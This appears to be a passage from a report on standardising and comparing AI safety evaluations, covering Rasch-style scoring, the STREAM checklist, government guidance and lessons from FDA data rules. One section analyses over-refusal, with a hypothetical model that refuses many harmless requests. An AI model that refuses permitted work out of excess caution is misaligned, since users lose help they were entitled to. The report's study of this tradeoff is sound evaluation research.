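log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i

The mixed model treats the question difficulties b_i as random draws from a larger population of possible questions, so analysts can use it to estimate generalized accuracy. NIST tried this approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower uncertainty intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, only some of which analysts can check.

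The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and the other about logical fallacies. When the same question was repeated, their answers varied more on the fallacy questions than on the table questions. Randomness is therefore a more plausible explanation when two laboratories' runs disagree on a fallacy question than when they disagree on a table question.

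UK AISI also argues for models with several levels, because evaluation data are nested: repeated attempts belong to questions, and questions belong to subjects. Ignoring this can make models look more or less capable than they are. An analyst could add the laboratory to such a model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i + c_L + e_mL

Here c_L is the average effect of laboratory L's protocol, and e_mL is any additional effect it has on model m. Converting scores with a shared model works only if the e_mL terms are small. If several laboratories have tested the same several models, an analyst can estimate the size of these terms instead of assuming they are zero. NIST's examples concern questions, tasks and languages, so they don't show how large the e_mL terms are in practice.

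### Too few models in common

Public data rarely allow that estimate, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in Evaluation Cards have results from only one party. To see why this matters, suppose that Laboratory A tested 50 models and Laboratory B tested 50 others, all on the same questions. B's models score higher. They might be better, or B's protocol might be more generous. In the formula,

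θ_m + c_L = (θ_m + k) + (c_L − k)

for any number k. Raising the ability of all B's models by k and lowering B's protocol effect by k gives exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data from these 100 models can distinguish the two explanations. One shared model can, but only by assuming that it responds to the protocols as the others do.

The Epoch index can still produce estimates from mostly single-party data, because it needs models tested on several benchmarks, not several laboratories' results for the same benchmark. But a good fit does not show that laboratory effects are small. If a developer consistently uses a favourable protocol for its own models, and nobody else tests those models, the index will count the protocol's effect as capability.

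Laboratories could create the missing overlap without repeating every test by running a few open models alongside the models they want to compare. The MMLU example suggests choosing open models from different families, with abilities close to those of the models under comparison. Leaving one or two of the open models out of the calculation would let laboratories check how well the conversion predicts those models' scores.

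### Capability and safety behaviour

A single ability scale makes sense when a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. This is often true of tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is why one number can predict so many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected. But they say their benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, so their results are not evidence that the method would work for safety behaviour. The weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found among refusal and bias benchmarks give reason to doubt that it would.

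Refusal illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a "safety" test has 100 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 100 harmless ones, which it should answer:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Q | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The Rasch model ranks models that take the same questions by their total correct, so it places Q as safer than P even though Q helps with harmful requests four times as often. As with refusal and over-refusal tests, caution tends to raise scores on the harmful requests and lower them on the harmless ones. An analyst could instead fit a scale of caution, with a negative discrimination for the harmless requests, but a high position on that scale would not always be desirable. Two separate scales would be more informative, though they would not produce a single ranking.

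A change of protocol is also less likely to affect all models equally when the test measures safety behaviour. If a developer has trained its model to resist one kind of attack, the model will seem much safer to a laboratory that uses that attack than to one that uses another. A model without that training may fail against both attacks, and a conversion based on its results would then be wrong for the trained model. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, may fit an ability scale better because they measure what a model can do, although refusals can lower those scores too.

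*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes a different way to deal with benchmarks that rank models inconsistently. Every model gets the same additional training for a benchmark before it is tested, so that the scores reflect the models' potential rather than how well each happened to be prepared. This could make capability tests easier to compare, if laboratories have enough access to train the models. It would be a poor way to compare refusals, because training a model to refuse would change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

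## Rules and incentives for adopting common standards in AI safety evaluation

Comparable test results mostly benefit people who do not run the tests. Regulators can judge whether a new model is more dangerous than an earlier one, hospitals can choose between products, and researchers can find mistakes in published scores. The developer does much of the extra work, and the comparison may rank its model below a competitor's.

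Developers also have to do this work when they are short of time. They publish their safety test results in *model reports* (also called system cards), usually when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several internal teams and outside evaluators working under time pressure. Someone rushing to finish a report will probably not look up details such as the token limit for each test.

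Developers may also not want their results to be easy to compare. On general benchmarks they want high scores, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or comparing their models with competitors' outdated scores. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score makes a release easier to justify. A developer can get a low score by testing the model only with its safeguards on, though users may later find ways around them, or by putting little effort into elicitation. A shared record of such a test therefore needs to describe the safeguards and the elicitation, because otherwise a model can appear safer simply because its developer tested it less thoroughly.

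Public grades give some developers a reason to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly because of its relatively strong transparency. OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. A company that expects a failing grade has less to gain from publishing easily comparable results, unless the graders also lower its grade for not disclosing them.

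### What a developer can safely disclose

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of a safety test, because they could help an attacker. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist meant to separate these details from the rest. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria.

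| Group | Criteria | One thing the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which capability the test measures, and what kind of attacker it would help |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is, and how many runs it comes from |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the same test |
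| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version worth one point. A report meets the minimum for test size if it gives the number of questions the model answered. If the laboratory used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the original number and an explanation of how the laboratory chose the questions. A laboratory that picked the hardest 50 questions out of 300 would report a lower benchmark score than one that used all 300, and a reader who saw only the benchmark's name could not tell why.

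STREAM also asks developers to explain what a score would mean and to say whether they decided this before or after running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of undergraduate science students, would be strong evidence that its model cannot solve laboratory problems like an expert. A higher score would only justify further testing, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping someone in a real laboratory.

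Sample questions are riskier to publish. STREAM requires one per test but lets developers black out the dangerous parts. McCaslin and colleagues' example asks for a protocol to enhance a characteristic of a pathogen, with the names of both removed. A reader can still see that the model has to write a long answer in four parts, that it may assume access to a high-security laboratory, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. These details distinguish the test from a quiz about facts, which a name such as "bioweapons knowledge" would not do.

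If even a redacted version would be dangerous, the developer can use an *attestation*. The developer gives the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the model report. STREAM then does not penalise the omission. Attestations are a good way to establish that a test was sound, but they are less useful for comparing results. Because readers don't see the prompts and settings, they can't tell whether another laboratory used the same ones. An institute that held the details from several developers could compare them itself and publish only the conclusion.

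STREAM grades how well a model report describes a test, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to notice the faults. The information must appear in the report itself. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper, a developer gets no credit for them unless the report repeats them. Readers therefore need only one document, but developers have to copy the same facts into every report. A factsheet that many run records can link to, like the one Bordes and colleagues designed, avoids the copying.

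### Three reports measured against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Two analysts usually graded each test separately, then all three authors discussed the disagreements and sent their verdicts to the companies for comment.

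A partial answer earns half a point, so the same count of criteria met "partially or fully" can correspond to a large range of scores. The last column below shows the range for each count.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Possible share of points |
|---|---|---|
| o3, laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 | 28–55% |
| o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 18–36% |
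| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 24–48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 13–26% |

The denominators differ because some criteria do not apply to every test. A multiple-choice quiz needs no human graders, for example, so its report cannot describe them.

Reed and colleagues also looked for the best treatment of each criterion in any of the reports. This reduced the list to 23 criteria, apparently because they merged alternatives such as those for human and automated grading. Of the 23, 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. For example, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores for the same test but no labelled intervals.

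No report even partly met any of the remaining seven criteria. One of these was a sufficiently detailed description of elicitation, which analysts most need when two laboratories disagree about what a model can do. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld these details because they could help attackers or had commercial value. They recommend publishing as much as possible and having a third party check the rest.

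The virology test also shows how much can depend on an unreported choice. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, and measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures.

| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer (SecureBio's later test) | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's results suggest that o3 was no better than its predecessor, while SecureBio's suggest that it was clearly better. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the models. A threshold for concern therefore has to specify the format as well as the benchmark. If a developer had required further testing for any score above 50%, o3 would have needed it under one format but not the other.

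OpenAI could not have warned readers that its format differed from the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. Reed and colleagues also had trouble making a like-for-like comparison. They added human experts' scores to help readers interpret Gemini's results, and found Gemini ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took the harder format and Gemini the easier one. This mismatch, which Reed and colleagues mention in a caption, makes the human baseline for that test hard to use.

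These results describe reporting before STREAM existed, so they don't show that developers ignored it or that it has helped. All three graders had helped write the standard. They accept that others could reasonably grade some answers differently, and they think reports have become more detailed over time. They recommend scoring newer reports the same way, which would be a fairer test of whether developers use the checklist.

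### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

STREAM describes what developers should publish about one kind of risk. Government bodies have since written more general advice, some of which covers the records evaluators should keep internally.

NIST's voluntary guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The international institutes still cited that draft in July, so NIST had apparently not replaced it by then. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST asks evaluators in the draft to consider reporting item-level results as well as averages, and lists the release of transcripts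 as an emerging practice.

The institutes' own guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first document of this kind. Much of it concerns how to choose and tune tests, but it also contains a fairly detailed list of things to record:

- the model's version, the company that served it, and any known details of how it was served
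- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompt templates, generation settings and scoring rules
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- complete logs of the tested model and of any model that judged its answers
- the purpose of each run, such as debugging, tuning or final testing.

The last item is easy to overlook. If someone uploads a whole folder of logs to a shared repository, an analyst could mistake a failed debugging run for a real result.

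The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends established software such as Inspect and Moonshot but does not prescribe a file format, so two evaluators could follow all of its advice and still produce logs that no single program can read. The network also advises evaluators to keep their logs, but does not require them to publish the logs. A converter like the one from Inspect to Every Eval Ever could turn these logs into common records if evaluators choose to release them.

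Even the word "evaluation" needs a mapping, because its meaning varies. The guidance uses it for a set of tasks and calls the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". A field named "evaluation ID" could therefore identify either one.

The network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores, because a company that serves a model may have degraded it without saying so. This check depends on developers reporting their settings too. The scores may also differ because the developer used a different prompt or token limit, and an evaluator who does not know the developer's settings cannot tell which explanation is correct.

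The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for safety. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies to behave in certain ways, or studies of how much AI improves people's performance (*uplift* studies), although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. STREAM also excludes uplift studies. NIST has started to fill this gap. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft of guidance, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, and comments are open until 22 February.

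Canada's principles are broader and less technical. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the purpose, method, model settings and limitations of a test, and to disclose any relationship with the developer. By default, evaluators should share as much as they can, but the level of detail depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can get sensitive details, and the developer can get a full account of its model's weaknesses. The principles are another reason to clarify the Every Eval Ever field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer, because its categories overlap.

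ISED also wants almost all evaluations to include a confidence interval, and its example shows why a shared format has to define one. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The usual formula, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, gives 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures match a different formula, known as the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where p is the score, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96

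Both methods are acceptable, and the Wilson interval is generally better for small tests. But two laboratories with identical results could report different intervals, so the data dictionary needs to name the method.

Readers can also conclude too much from overlapping intervals. Suppose two models score 83% and 87% on separate sets of 1,000 questions. Their intervals by the usual formula, 80.7–85.3% and 84.9–89.1%, overlap slightly, but the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

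The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more force than the other documents. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The international network explains that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an artefact of how the test was run), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result). A developer would have to record its settings to demonstrate reproducibility, but two developers could both have reproducible results under protocols that are not comparable.

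| Document | Main users | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 | Developers that report chemical and biological tests | Up to 28 details about each test and its interpretation | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Technical staff who test AI | Sound practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Voluntary |
| Network guidance, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Logs, versions and settings | Voluntary |
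| Canadian principles | All evaluators | Purpose, method, limits and conflicts of interest | Voluntary |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Signatories that develop the most advanced models | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Commitment tied to legal duties |

### Ways to get laboratories to use a standard

Evaluators can adopt a standard without waiting for developers. SecureBio follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 principles in every assessment it conducts, and adds some of its own. It has tested several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published reports independently of the developers. An evaluator that works with many developers also has a practical reason to keep its records in one format, because it can then reuse its software and compare a new model with those it has already tested.

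Governments can also support a common test. The NIST centre behind AI 800-2, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a partnership with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the partnership's first product, DualChem, which has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train on them, and has run about 30 advanced models itself. The models got about half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. Because Scale runs the test itself, the scores are comparable without developers having to disclose anything, but outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to trust Scale's protocol.

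Outside audits would create demand for better records, but not always for comparable ones. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy needs that developer's logs and has little reason to care whether a competitor stored the same fields. Common records become more useful when one auditor examines several companies or one regulator receives several audits. A law that requires audits without specifying what auditors must record could therefore produce careful reports whose results can't be combined.

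Medicine uses both a reporting checklist and a compulsory data format. CONSORT, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent for STREAM, lists what researchers should describe when they publish a clinical trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies seeking drug approval to submit their trial data in formats from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC). One format covers the data collected about each patient, and another covers the datasets used in the statistical analysis.

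The FDA completed its guidance in December 2014 and applied the requirement to trials that began after 17 December 2016 (a year later for some earlier-stage applications). Companies therefore had two years to change their systems and did not have to convert trials already under way. The agency also keeps a list of the versions it accepts, so it can add new ones and retire old ones without rewriting the law. Companies pay to prepare the data, and FDA reviewers can open a new application with software they already have.

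The requirement works because the FDA may refuse to review a drug if its maker doesn't comply. US AI developers face no equivalent penalty, and in March 2026 a group of civil rights organisations noted that the country had no comprehensive federal AI framework. Journals that required genomics researchers to deposit their data had some power over them, since researchers need to publish, but many of the deposited datasets were unusable. An AI regulator that copied the CDISC rule would also need staff to check that the contents of valid files were correct.

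CDISC formats specify how to store a blood pressure reading, but not whether a trial should measure blood pressure or count heart attacks. Two trials can therefore comply perfectly with CDISC and still be impossible to compare directly. The FDA can ask a company to measure something else, but it does so through its review of the trial's design, not the data format.

### Whether it is too early for a standard

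The main argument for adopting a standard now is that laboratories cannot recover information they never kept. Epidemiologists who pool data from old cohorts can use only the answers to questions asked decades ago. AI evaluators have less time, because a developer may change or withdraw a model within months. If nobody recorded which prompt produced a score, evaluators may be unable to rerun the test. Even an imperfect list of fields to record would save some of this information.

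The opposing worry is that evaluation methods are still changing, and a standard would keep the current ones in use after better ones appear. For example, Princeton researchers tested agents using 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal, with several runs of each task, rather than concentrating on what models can do.

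Suppose that two agents both succeed on 70% of attempts. One always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks and fails the other 30. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task. If a laboratory runs each task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, the first agent will succeed all five times on 70 tasks. The second will do so on only about 17, because 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A user could avoid the tasks that the first agent fails, but could not predict when the second would fail. A standard that allowed only one accuracy figure per agent would not record this difference.

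A standard could also keep a faulty test in use. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that confidently gave the right answer could lose marks because the answer key was wrong, and then appear overconfident. When the researchers removed the questions with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. If a regulator had required results on the original version, companies would have had to keep reporting scores affected by the errors.

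The National Fair Housing Alliance used a separate model to grade the answers in a test of racial bias in housing recommendations. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, warns that the whole test could stop working if the provider withdrew the grading model. A standard that names a particular grading model would have the same weakness. The letter adds that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures.

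Neither comment concludes that NIST should wait. Princeton's researchers call the draft a solid foundation, and the civil rights groups want tests for discrimination added early, before developers start optimising for targets that leave discrimination out. But these are only two responses, and NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so it is hard to know how many people raised stronger objections.

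ISED is more cautious about uniformity. It expects evaluators to use reporting templates more often, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. NIST is also pursuing a more flexible approach alongside AI 800-2. Its *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, helps each organisation design an assessment for its own needs. A bank and a hospital could both follow the framework and end up with assessments that have almost nothing in common, which may be best for each of them but won't help anyone compare their results.

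A format for records need not dictate how anyone runs a test, so supporters of shared schemas have a good reply to the worry about immature methods. Every Eval Ever works this way, with partial records and versioned fields. If laboratories keep item-level results from repeated runs, analysts can later calculate a new measure of reliability, even one nobody had thought of when the laboratories ran the tests. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should likewise number each version of their test code and distinguish bug fixes from changes in what the test measures.

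This reply is less convincing for fields that a repository requires. Every Eval Ever requires a score, so a careful written assessment by a group of experts may not fit. Some organisation must also decide what goes into the next version, and the 79 unresolved comments in its July 2026 review suggest that this can be slow. Contributors will tend to fill in the fields that exist and forget information that has no field. But if a schema is flexible enough to accept incomplete records, the repository can grow very large without making many results comparable. Most of Every Eval Ever's rows come from a website that collects results from papers, so its size is weak evidence that developers have chosen to adopt the format.

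Developers may also optimise for the form, giving answers that satisfy it without doing the work it asks about. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. STREAM asks what experience the writers of the test questions had and whether someone independently checked the answer key, rather than just whether a report describes how developers built the test. A developer would find it hard to answer these questions convincingly without having done some of the work.

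STREAM applies only to tests that appear in a report. Suppose a developer has two tests, one with 80% of the available points and one with 40%. Its average is 60%, but it can raise this to 80% by leaving out the second test. Ranking developers by their STREAM scores would reward this omission. If developers had to register a list of planned tests before seeing the results, readers could see which tests were left out.

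How much a standard favours large companies depends mostly on what it requires. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences, and they hope a template will save developers time. A small evaluator that uses Inspect already has most of the settings in its logs. Attestations could be harder for a start-up, which may not find a government institute willing to examine its tests.

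Rules about how to run tests would cost much more to follow than rules about how to record them. Princeton's researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Batzner and colleagues estimated that re-running their collection once would cost about $221,000, so five runs would cost about $1.1 million under the same assumptions, and testing agents would cost more. A large developer could absorb its share of the increase more easily than a university group. The international network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Until someone answers those questions, a regulator could require every laboratory to record how many runs it did without requiring five.
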